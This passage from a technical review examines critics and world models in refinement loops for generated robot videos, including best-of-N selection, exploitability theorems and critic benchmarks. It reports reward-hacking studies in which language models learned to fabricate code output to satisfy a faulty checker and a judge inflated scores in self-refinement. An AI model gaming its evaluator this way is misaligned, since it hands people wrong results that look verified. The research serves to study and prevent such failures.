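Some systems accept the first clip that passes the critic instead of keeping the highest-scoring one. For these, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) compares the critic with one that accepts good outputs equally often but never accepts a bad one. Over $N$ attempts, the chance of ending with a good output is lower with the real critic by at most $N$ times its false-positive rate. If one bad clip in a thousand passes, false positives lower that chance by at most 1.6 percentage points over 16 attempts. If one in fifty passes, the bound is 32 points, a weak guarantee. Small searches can therefore treat a good critic as if it were perfect, but in large searches its false positives limit the chance of ending with a good output.

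Many failed attempts suggest that a task is hard, and on hard tasks bad outputs make up more of what the critic accepts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this effect for mathematical reasoning. Human experts who re-checked the accepted answers for the paper found that the share of false positives rose with the number of attempts the problem had needed. Language-model judges underestimated that share. A video accepted on the twentieth try therefore deserves less confidence than one accepted on the first.

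More attempts can also stop being worthwhile. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) assigns a penalty to false positives, such as code that passes its tests but contains a subtle bug. Easy tasks succeed within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where a passing answer is more likely to be wrong. If the penalty is high enough, the best number of attempts is zero. The penalty may well be high for a robot, since a false positive could mean driving a gripper into a cup.

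### Why an imperfect world model can be exploited

When the clip is a robot's plan, the world model can be wrong as well as the critic. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a mathematical paper from May 2026, defines what it means for such an error to mislead a planner. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its value $J_T(\pi)$ is the total reward it can expect if the world behaves according to $T$, with later rewards counting for less. Two descriptions of the world, $T$ and $T'$, are *exploitable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

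$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

Let $T$ be the real world and $T'$ the world model. Policy $\pi$ moves the gripper around a cup, and $\pi'$ moves it straight through the cup. If the cup offers no resistance in $T'$, $\pi'$ finishes sooner and looks better than $\pi$ there, but in $T$ it knocks the cup over. The definition concerns only how policies are ranked, so a world model can make many small errors without being exploitable, as long as none of them reverses a preference between policies.

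The main theorem shows that exploitation is nearly impossible to rule out if the planner has enough freedom. It applies to any set of policies that contains some policy and every small adjustment to that policy's action probabilities. On such a set, two world models are always exploitable unless they rank every pair of policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises its value under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies before and after the change form an exploitable pair. Avoiding this requires the two models to agree everywhere about which changes are improvements, and the paper shows that they must then rank all policies the same way. Restricting the planner to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help.

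The same theorem applies to two ways of scoring behavior in a single world, such as the critic's score and the quality that people want. Skalse and colleagues had already proved this case in 2022. If a critic disagrees with people about any ranking, a sufficiently flexible generator can therefore game it, at least in the finite settings that the theorem covers.

#### The safe horizon

Tiny reversals may not matter, so the paper also asks when two models can't disagree by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ in both directions. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the world model assigns to the wrong next states, over all situations and actions. No disagreement can exceed the tolerance as long as the planning horizon is no longer than

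$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The planning horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, where each further step multiplies the weight of a reward by $\gamma$. If the tolerance is 1, the maximum reward for one step, the safe horizon is 11 steps for a world model that is at most 1% wrong and about four steps for one that is at most 10% wrong.

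These figures describe the worst case. In two exploitable examples with a horizon of ten, the actual disagreements were 0.66 and 4.35, whereas the theorem's upper bounds were about 8.8 and 8.5. A planner that exceeds its safe horizon loses the guarantee but may still plan well.

#### What this means for two or three rounds of refinement

The safe horizon measures how far ahead the planner looks inside the world model, regardless of how many times it refines the plan. A fifty-step plan therefore has a long horizon even if the system revises it only three times, and a single-step plan has a short one even after a thousand revisions.

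The theorem proves that a large set of policies contains a wrongly ranked pair. A short loop may never compare those two policies, so the theorem doesn't imply that the loop will fail. Three rounds might produce four plans, all of which the world model ranks correctly. They might also produce the route through the cup, and a single round is enough to choose it. Searching less leaves fewer chances for a mistake, but the theorem doesn't give the probability of one.

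The main theorem does not cover a loop that chooses among a few fixed policies. For world models, the paper finds no general guarantee of safety in that case and leaves the exact conditions as an open question. For critics, however, almost any finite set of policies has some imperfect scoring rule that never reverses a true preference, although the result does not help an engineer find it. The proofs also cover only worlds with finitely many states and actions, so applying them to video, which has continuous motion, is an extrapolation.

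### Which errors can a generator learn to exploit?

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 synthesis of 58 studies of language-model training, conclude that the structure of a critic's errors matters more than their rate. An error is random if it depends only on whether the output is good. If the critic accepts a bad output with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a good one with probability $\rho^-$, the expected reward is

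$$\rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,r^*$$

where $r^*$ is 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one. With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, a good output still earns 0.7 more than a bad one on average. Training then mostly gets slower, since no habit of the model brings on the errors.

That reassurance doesn't apply to best-of-$N$ selection. Training averages over thousands of outputs, but selection returns only the highest-scoring clip, so a false positive with the top score is chosen whether the critic's error was random or systematic.

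A systematic error depends on some feature of the output, such as a particular word. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the model can produce that feature often enough for training to reinforce it. Their main example comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), in which Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They altered an accurate checker to accept any answer containing a chosen word.

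With the accurate checker, Qwen3-1.7B, the smaller of the two main models, reached 85.6% on pass@1, the share of single attempts that are correct. It still reached 82.2% when the checker accepted a random half of all wrong answers. When the checker accepted every answer containing "python", pass@1 fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write code for the sum and then make up the code's output. For the sum above, one such answer was −33.054 instead of 79.637. Accepting answers with the word "Certainly" did less harm because the model could put that word in front of a correct calculation, and pass@1 levelled off at 64.3%.

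Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how often the trigger appears before training and by its *conditional advantage*, which is how far above or below average the accurate checker scores outputs containing the trigger. The phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same negative advantage. The first appeared in 12.8% of initial outputs, and training with it as the trigger ended with 2% of answers correct. The second appeared in 5.9%, and training ended with 89% correct. A different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty checker did it no harm.

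Egashira and colleagues also made the "python" error occur only some of the time. At 80%, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the error and learned almost as well as with the accurate checker. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that is too low, but the conditional advantage as originally defined uses the accurate checker, so it doesn't depend on how often the error occurs and can't explain the result. A likelier reason is that a correct answer always earns the reward, while a wrong one containing "python" now earns it only half the time, so using the word stops being worthwhile once the model can solve most of the sums.

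All of these are text experiments, and Egashira and colleagues planted the errors themselves. The principle is more likely than the numbers to hold for video. A critic that accepted any clip showing the words "physics verified" would pose no danger when training a generator that can't draw legible text, but one that accepted any clip in which almost nothing moves would be a serious problem, because some generators already make such clips. Error rates measured on a fixed set of videos can't distinguish these two cases.

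The number of cases in which a critic makes the same mistake may also matter. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. They kept the checker's overall error rate fixed and varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. Before training, 12.8% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training cut this share to 2.5%, because the checker penalized that answer on the other problems and the model uses the same weights for all of them. When the same wrong answer was accepted on every problem, the share ended at 16%, a rise within the margin of error, but at the next higher learning rate it rose sharply in all ten runs. By analogy, a critic that wrongly accepts stillness in every scene would be more dangerous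 than one that makes a different mistake in each.

### Essays that a model refined for its own judge

Most refinement loops don't train anything, so these predictions may not apply to them. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this on college application essays. One copy of a language model judged the essay, giving scores and written advice, and another copy revised it. They repeated this five times for each of 23 human-written essays. Three human raters scored every version using the same rubric as the judge, and no rater saw two versions from the same sequence.

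When GPT-3.5 was both writer and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. In one published example, the first revision mainly rephrased the story, yet the judge's score for details rose from 5 to 8.

Pan and colleagues also had the same model score each version without seeing the earlier rounds. Those scores stayed close to the human ones, so the inflation didn't come simply from using a language model as judge. They also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was clear when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and it grew when that number went from one to three. When the roles saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant, but with only 23 essays in each condition, that doesn't show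 there was no gap. GPT-4 showed a weaker effect, and the human scores for its essays were rising by the end.

Experiments therefore support the finding about shared context, although mainly with one model. Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge misread the rubric in the same way because they are the same model, but this explanation is untested because they never tried two different models. For a video loop, the simplest precaution their results suggest is to show the critic only the new clip, without the earlier criticism and prompts. Liu and colleagues' loop already comes close to this, since the VLM receives no record of earlier rounds in their formula.

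No later study appears to have repeated the essay experiment with human raters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a similar failure in self-improving software agents, where an edit with no real content raised the judge's score, and compares it to the essay study. The closest controlled result is in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), which trained a model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. That experiment used training rather than refinement within a conversation, but the correct answers are known. In three of five runs, the share of answers the judge passed rose sharply, in one case from 65% to 81%, while the share of correct answers stayed near 24%.

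In the same run, a judge built on a different model, Qwen3-4B, also came to accept more wrong answers, with the share rising from 35% to 62%. A shared model may therefore not be the whole explanation, and replacing the critic with another company's model may leave much of the problem in place. A verifier that solved each problem before seeing the proposed answer wrongly accepted only about 0.5% of answers. The nearest equivalent for video would be to have a critic predict where the ball should end up before it watches the clip.

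## Tests of critics against human labels

A refinement loop's potential gains and its risk of going wrong depend on which videos its critic misjudges. To find these errors, researchers ask people to label a fixed set of videos and compare the critic's answers with the labels. They don't feed the scores to a generator or use them to select videos, so the results show how the critic performs before any optimization.

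### Ranking a good clip above a bad one

A common measure of agreement is AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct acceptances against false ones. It is the probability that the critic gives a higher score to a random video that people rated plausible than to a random one that they rated implausible, with a tie counting as half. A critic that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so rating every video two points too high doesn't change it.

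Milkey and colleagues used this measure in October 2026 on the 439 robot videos in *PhysicsLENS*. They tested ten open-weight VLMs, including Qwen3-VL, InternVL3, Llama-4-Scout and Gemma-3. Nearly all received eight evenly spaced frames per clip. When asked only how physically plausible each video was, the models had an average AUC of 0.53. A system using such a critic to choose between a good clip and a bad one would keep the good one 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the 320 clips whose prompts matched what the starting frame showed, the best VLM reached 0.63 and three of the ten fell below 0.5.

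The same VLMs averaged 0.71 when asked whether the robot had completed its task. Part of the difference is probably that the last frame often shows whether a cup is on the shelf, whereas a hand may pass through the cup between two sampled frames. Frame sampling can't explain all of the difference, because another study, described below, found that changing how a critic samples frames helped little.

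Members of the research team, mainly graduate students, rated the clips. Each clip received only one rating, so it is unknown how often a second rater would have disagreed, and an AUC of 1 may not have been attainable. Noisy labels are still unlikely to explain a result this close to chance, because better questions raised the score against the same labels.

### Better questions and measured motion

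Milkey and colleagues replaced the general question with one that listed specific errors, such as an object that vanishes, hovers in mid-air, passes through another object, takes on an impossible shape or moves when nothing touches it. They also instructed the VLM to ignore whether the action succeeded and how much motion there was. On the 320 ordinary clips, the average AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.64. Qwen3-VL-32B improved from 0.55 to 0.75 and InternVL3-14B from 0.51 to 0.71.

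The instruction about motion may have mattered as much as the list. A VLM that marks a robot down for doing nothing will give low scores to MAGI's nearly motionless clips, which people rated as the most plausible. This could also explain the scores below 0.5. The study didn't test the two changes separately.

The new question did not help every model. Gemma-3-12B got slightly worse (0.61 to 0.59) and Mistral-Small-3.1 stayed at 0.53, so a prompt that works for one critic may not work for another. The gain does carry over to other kinds of video. All three VLMs tested improved on 926 clips from VideoPhy-2, an older benchmark of everyday actions, with Qwen3-VL-32B going from 0.645 to 0.720. Milkey and colleagues left out the clips that people rated in the middle of the scale, which makes that test easier than real use.

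They also added measurements that need no language model. Software computed 38 numbers for each video, such as how fast tracked points moved, how sharply they accelerated and how many disappeared in the middle of the frame, where objects should not vanish. They used part of the human labels to choose five of these numbers and set their weight relative to the VLM's answer. With the original general question, this raised the average plausibility AUC from 0.53 to 0.61. For detecting whether a clip contained any violation, the average rose from 0.58 to 0.72.

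Little of the second gain came from the VLMs, because the measurements alone reached 0.70. The measurements also didn't help the strongest critic judge plausibility. Qwen3-VL-32B with the specific question scored 0.75 on ordinary clips without them and 0.74 with them. Measured motion therefore mainly helps weak critics. It also had an advantage over the plain VLMs, because the fitting step learned from human labels of videos made by the same four generators.

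#### Recognizing the generator

An evaluator can do well on a mixed set of videos without examining any of them closely. Milkey and colleagues tested a rule that gives every video the average human rating of the generator that made it. On the 119 clips with a hidden property, such as tea as thick as molasses, this rule reached an AUC of 0.72 for plausibility, compared with 0.71 for the full evaluator, which combines all ten VLMs with the motion measurements.

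The rule works because the generators differ so much in quality. It would be useless in a refinement loop, where every clip usually comes from one generator, so the relevant measure there is the AUC among clips from the same generator. The rule scores 0.5 on that measure by construction. The full evaluator still reached 0.67 for plausibility on the hidden-property clips and 0.76 for task completion, down from 0.71 and 0.81 on the mixed set. Differences in quality between generators probably inflate any published AUC that pools several of them.

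#### Finding the fault

A loop that rewrites prompts needs a critic that can identify the right fault. When Milkey and colleagues asked critics which type of violation a clip contained, the average AUC was between 0.53 and 0.58 for most types. Fluids were the exception at 0.82, perhaps because visible liquid suggests the answer. The task is hard partly because 66% of the faulty clips had more than one type of violation. Still, a critic may correctly reject a clip but misidentify the fault, leading the prompt rewriter to address the wrong problem.

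### The bias toward "plausible"

AUC does not depend on the threshold a critic uses to separate good clips from bad, so it does not measure how many faulty clips the critic accepts. That number depends on VLMs' strong tendency to call videos plausible.

*TRAVL*, from October 2025, introduced ImplausiBench, which pairs 150 real videos with 150 generated ones that start from the same frame and go visibly wrong. When asked only for a verdict, the open model LLaVA-NeXT accepted 98.7% of the real videos but also 90% of the generated ones, so its score on real videos would be misleading on its own. In a harder version, the VLM had to say what was wrong, and people judged its explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct on all the real videos but only 41.3% of the generated ones, while GPT-4o was correct on 84.7% of the real videos and 32.7% of the generated ones.

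Wang, Wang and Zhang (2025) found the same pattern in *PhyDetEx*, using a test set called PID. In ImplausiBench, the real videos are all plausible and the generated ones are all implausible, so a critic could score well just by detecting which videos are generated. PID prevents this by including generated videos among its 250 plausible clips. MiniCPM-V 4.5 accepted 97.6% of the plausible clips and 89.6% of the implausible ones.

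One of those clips shows a dolphin that stays in the air above the sea, at nearly the same height, without coming down. MiniCPM-V and LLaVA-OneVision both described a dolphin jumping out of the water. They replaced the impossible event with the nearest ordinary one. A critic that does this would presumably report a bounce in the ball and wall example.

A small gap between the two acceptance rates means that a critic's approval carries little information:

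| Critic | Test | Plausible clips accepted | Implausible clips accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, as released | ImplausiBench | 98.7% | 90.0% | 8.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, ordinary fine-tuning | ImplausiBench | 45.3% | 16.7% | 28.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, TRAVL fine-tuning | ImplausiBench | 57.3% | 16.0% | 41.3 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | PID | 97.6% | 89.6% | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, as released | PID | 86.4% | 42.8% | 43.6 |
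| Qwen3-VL 30B | PID | 90.0% | 41.6% | 48.4 |
| PhyDetEx (fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B) | PID | 89.2% | 24.4% | 64.8 |

Wang and colleagues recommend a different summary, the F1 score, which combines the share of plausible clips a critic accepts with the share of its acceptances that are correct. F1 is a poor way to detect critics that accept nearly every clip. A critic that accepted every clip in PID would score 66.7, and MiniCPM-V, which nearly does so, scores 68.0. PhyDetEx leads MiniCPM-V by 57 points on the gap but by only 15.5 on F1.

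#### Telling the critic that a video is generated

VLMs learn mostly from real footage, in which nothing impossible happens. Wang and colleagues suspected that this leads the models to treat videos as real and miss their faults. They tested this on an earlier benchmark, Impossible Videos, with three prompts. In the first, they told the model nothing about the video's origin; in the second, that it might be generated; and in the third, that it was generated.

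Across the three prompts, InternVL2.5 26B caught 65%, 82% and 90% of implausible videos, but accepted only 78%, 60% and 52% of plausible ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have a latent understanding of physics, which is suppressed when they assume a video is real. But the gap between the share of implausible videos this model caught and the share of plausible videos it wrongly rejected was 43 points with the first prompt and 42 with each of the others. The hint made the model more likely to call any video implausible, but no better at telling plausible videos from implausible ones. The effect also varied a lot between models. Qwen2.5-VL 72B hardly changed, catching 51% of implausible videos with the first prompt and 56% with the third.

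All the plausible videos in this benchmark were real, so the third prompt's statement was false for every one of them. Some of the extra false alarms may come from the model relying on that statement. In a refinement loop, the statement would be true.

Making a critic stricter on every clip matters when the system accepts the first clip that passes, as SOPHIA does, because fewer bad clips get through and the system requires more attempts. It matters much less for best-of-N selection, because lowering every candidate's score equally leaves the winner the same. Selection benefits from changes that reorder the clips, such as the list of specific errors in *PhysicsLENS*.

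#### Fine-tuning and false alarms

*TRAVL* tried to correct the bias by training the VLMs on about 3,500 videos with questions and answers. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the share of impossible videos that LLaVA-NeXT accepted from 90% to 17%, but the fine-tuned model also rejected 55% of the real ones. The full TRAVL method, which adds components that relate patches within a frame and track moving patches across frames, rejected 43% of the real videos.

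This is more than a greater tendency to flag videos, since the gap grew from 9 to 41 points. The critic would still be awkward to use, because a loop that discards four in ten good clips wastes generation time, and a prompt rewriter that receives complaints about a good clip may ruin it. The result also does not show that motion tracking was what the critic lacked. The component that only relates patches within a single frame produced a gap of 38 points by itself, compared with 35 for the tracking component, and that difference is too small to interpret with 150 videos of each type.

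The explanations improved less than the verdicts. The TRAVL version of LLaVA-NeXT flagged 84% of the impossible videos when it only had to label them, but people judged its explanation correct for 52.7% of them.

PhyDetEx avoided the trade-off between rejecting implausible clips and accepting plausible ones. Fine-tuning reduced the share of implausible clips that Qwen2.5-VL accepted from 43% to 24%, and the model accepted slightly more plausible clips than before. Wang and colleagues credit the training data. They took 2,588 real videos, had a language model rewrite each caption so that one physical event became impossible, and generated a video from the new caption. The two videos in a pair share their setting, so the model can't separate them by subject. It could still learn to separate them by the visual traces of generation, since every plausible training example is real. PID includes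 plausible generated clips, which offers some reassurance that it didn't, but the main results don't report those clips separately. The starting model may also have helped, since Qwen2.5-VL was already far less biased than LLaVA-NeXT.

### How well do people do?

People also miss physical faults, so a critic's misses are more informative when compared with theirs. In *Physion-Eval*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) asked 16 untrained viewers to mark each clip in a random mix of real and generated videos as physically realistic or not. The generated clips came from five recent generators, including Kling 2.5, Sora 2 and the open model Wan 2.2. The researchers had kept only source scenes whose generated versions had a clear fault, so accepting a generated clip was always an error. Ten VLMs, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-VL, judged the same kind of material.

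Gemini 3.0 Pro missed more than 74% of the faulty clips filmed from a third-person view and more than 90% of those filmed from a first-person view. For the comparison with people, Zhang and colleagues report Youden's J, the share of real clips accepted minus the share of faulty clips accepted. This is the gap in the table above.

| Viewpoint | Untrained viewers, range over five generators | Best VLM |
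|---|---|---|
| Third person | 24.9 to 37.1 points | 19.1 points |
| First person | 48.4 to 61.8 points | 9.8 points |

The VLMs are far behind human viewers on first-person clips. The best VLM comes much closer to the viewers on third-person clips, but the viewers themselves aren't very good at judging these. If they accepted 95% of the real clips, a gap of 30 points would mean that they also accepted 65% of the faulty ones. Viewers were instructed to call a clip realistic unless they saw a clear fault, which made them more likely to accept faulty clips. Zhang and colleagues describe the faults as readily detectable by ordinary viewers, which is fair for the first-person clips but too strong for the third-person ones.

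First-person video matters most for robots, because many carry a camera on the head or wrist, but the generators do worst at it. Trained annotators with science or engineering degrees found at least one fault in 93.5% of the first-person clips, compared with 83.3% of the third-person clips.

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve detection by varying how the VLMs sampled frames and by letting them reason at length before answering, but neither made much difference. When a VLM did report a fault, the reason it gave was often wrong. In one clip, a piece of ice sprays water for no reason and then grows as it melts. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead reported a shadow artifact that wasn't there, and gave the wrong time.

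The high rate of faults makes acceptance rates like MiniCPM-V's even more harmful. As a rough illustration, suppose that 17% of a generator's third-person clips are sound and that each critic behaves as it did on PID. If a loop stops at the first accepted clip, MiniCPM-V would raise the share of sound clips only from 17% to 18%. PhyDetEx would raise it to 42%, but most accepted clips would still be faulty.

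### The newest models and critics trained for the job

Results on older VLMs could be out of date. *WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of generated robot videos, includes the most recent systems. Annotators with robotics experience checked each of 200 test videos against seven criteria. Six concern physics, such as whether objects stay solid, move only when something touches them and have support. The seventh is whether the video follows the instruction. Of the 1,400 judgements, 610 are violations, so a critic that approved everything would be right 56% of the time.

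Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 71.1% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 66.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 61.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48.1%, but a quarter of its replies weren't in the required format and counted as wrong. It was right on about 64% of the rest.

These figures hide the familiar bias toward approval, but it can be calculated from accuracy and F1. For GPT-6 Astra, an accuracy of 66.83% means about 464 errors. F1 is twice the number of correct approvals, divided by the sum of that doubled number and the errors. The reported F1 of 0.7612 therefore implies about 740 correct approvals out of a possible 790. Only 50 of the errors are false alarms, and the other 414 are violations that the model approved, or 68% of all violations. The same calculation shows that Gemini 3.8 Flash approved about 50% of violations. The newest models still clearly lean toward approval, although Gemini's gap of about 37 points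 is respectable.

GPT-6 Astra also helped produce the labels. It wrote explanations for the violations that people had marked, and when it couldn't explain one, the annotators looked at the video again. If this affected the labels, it should have brought them closer to the model's own judgments.

#### WorldPhy's trained critic

Chu and colleagues used the rest of their roughly 12,000 human ratings to train a critic, WorldPhyReward, from the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. For each criterion, the critic writes a reason and then a 0 or a 1. It was right 73.7% of the time, more often than every general VLM tested, but only 2.6 points ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini was 3 points ahead on whether objects have support and move plausibly, which is one of the two criteria on which all 13 generators in the study scored worst.

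During training, the critic tended to overlook subtle faults, so Chu and colleagues doubled the weight of the text that describes violations. By the same calculation as before, this cut the share of violations that the critic approved from about 72% to 43% and raised its false alarms from 4% to 14%. As in *TRAVL*, the stricter critic rejected more good clips, but the increase was much smaller relative to the drop in approved violations.

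A critic trained on videos from a few generators might recognize only those generators' mistakes. To check this, Chu and colleagues showed people pairs of videos made from the same instruction and starting image and asked which they preferred, if either. The critic WorldPhyReward matched their answers on 39 of 50 pairs from the three generators it had trained on, and on 38 of 50 pairs from other generators, including Kling 3.0. Seven other trained video critics matched between 17 and 28 answers on the second set.

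That result is the best evidence so far that a specialized critic can judge new generators. But the test used only 50 pairs, so the true rate for new generators could be anywhere from about 63% to 86%. The instructions and starting images came from the same 300 tasks as the training videos, so only the generators were new.

Critics trained on other kinds of video did badly on these robot videos. The scores from VideoPhy-2-AutoEval, a critic built for everyday actions, had a correlation of 0.09 with the human physics scores, compared with 0.62 for WorldPhyReward and 0.43 for the next best critic. Training on human labels evidently works for videos similar to the training videos, so an engineer who uses a ready-made critic in a new domain should expect to retest it.

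#### One criterion at a time

Lin and colleagues also trained a critic, PhyJudge-9B, on the human ratings in *PhyGround*. Each query covers one criterion and includes two or three questions about things a viewer could observe. These questions resemble the list of errors in *PhysicsLENS*, but they are tailored to one physical law. Because each criterion has its own query, a judgement about shadows, for example, doesn't influence one about collisions.

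The training labels are more reliable than most. Lin and colleagues filtered out careless work from 459 annotators, then split the remaining ratings in half. The two halves gave nearly the same ranking of the eight generators (rank correlation above 0.90). This agreement doesn't guarantee reliable ratings of individual clips, many of which had only two or three raters.

PhyJudge-9B's reported aggregate relative bias is 3.3%, compared with 16.6% for Gemini-3.1-Pro. The trained critic's scores are therefore closer to human scores overall, which a fair benchmark comparison of generators requires. In a loop, however, the critic must pick the better of two clips, and a critic with low aggregate bias can still often be wrong about single clips if its errors cancel out. Lin and colleagues trained the critic on videos from seven generators and held out the eighth, Veo 3.1. As in *WorldPhy*, the training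 data included the same prompts and starting frames as the test, paired with other generators' videos.

### When the scores start to decide which clips survive

The test by Chu and colleagues comes closest to the conditions of a loop. In 20 of its first 50 pairs, both clips come from the same generator and prompt, so choosing between them is best-of-two selection. But the paper doesn't report results for those pairs separately, and two is a small number of candidates.

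A critic that does well on a fixed set of videos can still select badly when it has more candidates to choose from. For example, the flaw described earlier appears in one clip in fifty and fools the critic completely. If half of a generator's clips are bad and the critic correctly ranks every clip without the flaw, its AUC is 0.96, far better than that of any critic described here, because the flawed clips make up only 4% of the bad ones. Yet the system returns a bad clip about 13% of the time when it chooses from four clips, and 73% of the time when it chooses from 64. Picking at random would return a bad clip 50% of the time. AUC averages over all pairs of good and bad clips, but selection depends on the few highest-scoring clips, and a test set of a few hundred videos has almost no examples of those.

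Rewriting prompts or training the generator to raise a critic's score changes which clips are produced. A critic's miss rate of 24% or 43% was measured on the mix of faults that today's generators produce. Optimization removes the faults that the critic detects, so the critic can miss a larger share of the remaining faults even though it hasn't changed.

A critic that reproduced the *PhysicsLENS* ratings exactly could still be gamed, because it would also rank the nearly motionless robots first. The improved question told the VLM to ignore the amount of motion, which brings the critic closer to those ratings but removes a reason it might have had to reject such clips.

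## Before-and-after tests of refined videos

A before-and-after test scores a generator's first videos, runs the refinement loop and scores the new ones. It needs an independent rater that can detect the faults the loop is meant to repair. It should also include a control that uses the same effort without the criticism, since a second attempt or a longer prompt might work just as well. None of the tests below meets all these conditions.

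### Scores from the loop's own critic

*Physics Question Scene Graph* (Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues, June 2026) tested a loop whose critic, PQSG, scores a video using linked yes/no questions. A VLM writes the questions from the prompt. Object questions check whether things are present ("Are there two pillows?"), and action questions check whether they do what the prompt describes. Physics questions cover consequences not stated in the prompt, such as whether a pillow dents when a ball lands on it. If the video has no pillow, the system skips the question about the dent and counts it as a "no". The score is the share of questions answered "yes".

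In the refinement test, the video generator Wan 2.2 made a video, PQSG scored it, and GPT-5.5 rewrote the prompt to stress whatever was missing or wrong. The average score rose by nearly 15% after the first rewrite. It rose again after the second, to 81.9%, and then levelled off.

The loop gives the rewriter the questions that the last video failed, then scores the next video on the same questions. This would do no harm if the questions were good and the answers accurate. The questions seem good, because when people answer them, the score correlates at 0.80 with human ratings of the videos. The correlation is only 0.48 when a VLM answers, and the loop relies on a VLM's answers. GPT-5.5 agreed with people on 88% of object questions, 63% of action questions and 65% of physics questions. In one video, burning paper shoots smoke out sideways like a flare, but the older GPT-5 described the smoke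 as rising with a slight drift. A loop with GPT-5 as its critic would never pass this fault on to the rewriter.

Because some questions depend on others, the score is also very sensitive to missing objects. Suppose a prompt produces fifteen questions and the generator leaves out a tennis ball on which six other questions depend. The video then fails seven questions. A rewrite that makes the ball more prominent could raise the score by up to 47 points without making anything fall more realistically. Pothiraj and colleagues report only the loop's average gain over all the questions, so it is unclear how much of that gain concerns physics.

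They also scored the videos with VideoPhy-2-AutoEval, the critic for everyday actions described earlier, which was not used in the loop. Its scores also rose, but only slightly, which is modest support for a real improvement. In the same project's tests on other generators' videos, this critic's scores had a correlation of only 0.35 with people's overall ratings, so a small rise could reflect either a small improvement or a larger one that it mostly did not detect.

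The gain may come from GPT-5.5 writing fuller prompts rather than from the criticism. One way to test this is to have GPT-5.5 expand the same prompts without seeing any criticism. Luck is a less likely explanation, because the loop as described scores each new video whether or not it is better than the last.

### Automatic scores from outside the loop

Chi and colleagues report an overall benchmark score for three generators with and without their SOPHIA loop, in which a critic's comments drive the prompt rewriting:

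| Generator | Without SOPHIA | With SOPHIA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoW, built on Cosmos 2 | 49.39 | 51.97 | +2.58 |
| Cosmos 2 | 42.71 | 50.53 | +7.82 |
| Cosmos 1 | 41.76 | 39.63 | −2.13 |

The loop helped plain Cosmos 2 most. With refinement, it scored higher than the unrefined WoW model, and its gap to the refined WoW model was 1.4 points, down from 6.7. WoW may benefit less from a detailed prompt because it has already learned to interpret short robot instructions. The loop lowered Cosmos 1's score, so adding it to a generator can make results worse. An older model may follow long prompts less well, although Chi and colleagues did not test this.

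The changes also include the effect of SOPHIA's initial prompt expansion, which doesn't depend on the critic. Chi and colleagues report human ratings only for the unrefined models, so those ratings can't show whether people noticed the gain.

#### A comparison with real footage

The loop by Liu and colleagues, which continues real videos, was tested on Physics-IQ, a benchmark that doesn't use a VLM as judge. Physics-IQ compares each generated continuation with a recording of what actually happened, measuring where and when things move and how much the pixel values differ. Fooling a VLM can't raise this score, but the benchmark may penalize a physically valid continuation that differs from the recording.

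The headline result is a rise from 56.31, a baseline from the benchmark's leaderboard, to 62.38. The scores for the individual rounds are less encouraging:

| Round of the loop | 16 denoising steps | 32 denoising steps |
|---|---|---|
| First | 49.80 | 49.49 |
| Second | 48.31 (partly refined) | not reported |
| Third | 51.65 | not reported |
| Fourth | 52.92 | 49.15 (partly refined) |

All of these scores are below the baseline. Between the first and fourth rounds, the score rose by 3.1 points with 16 denoising steps and fell by 0.3 points with 32. Liu and colleagues got the 62.38 only by combining the best outputs from all six runs.

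Selection alone could produce a gain of that size. If the benchmark score is roughly an average over videos and the six runs differ only by luck, the best of three attempts at a video should score 0.85 standard deviations above average, and the best of six should score 1.27 above. Combining three of the runs gave 57.09, 7.9 points above their average, and combining all six gave a score 12.2 points above theirs. If the selection always picked the highest-scoring video, a standard deviation of about 9.5 points between attempts at the same video would account for both gains. That much variation is plausible, and it would produce the gains even if the criticism had no effect. The criticism may still have helped some videos, but the combined score is not evidence that it did.

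#### A critic that checks descriptions

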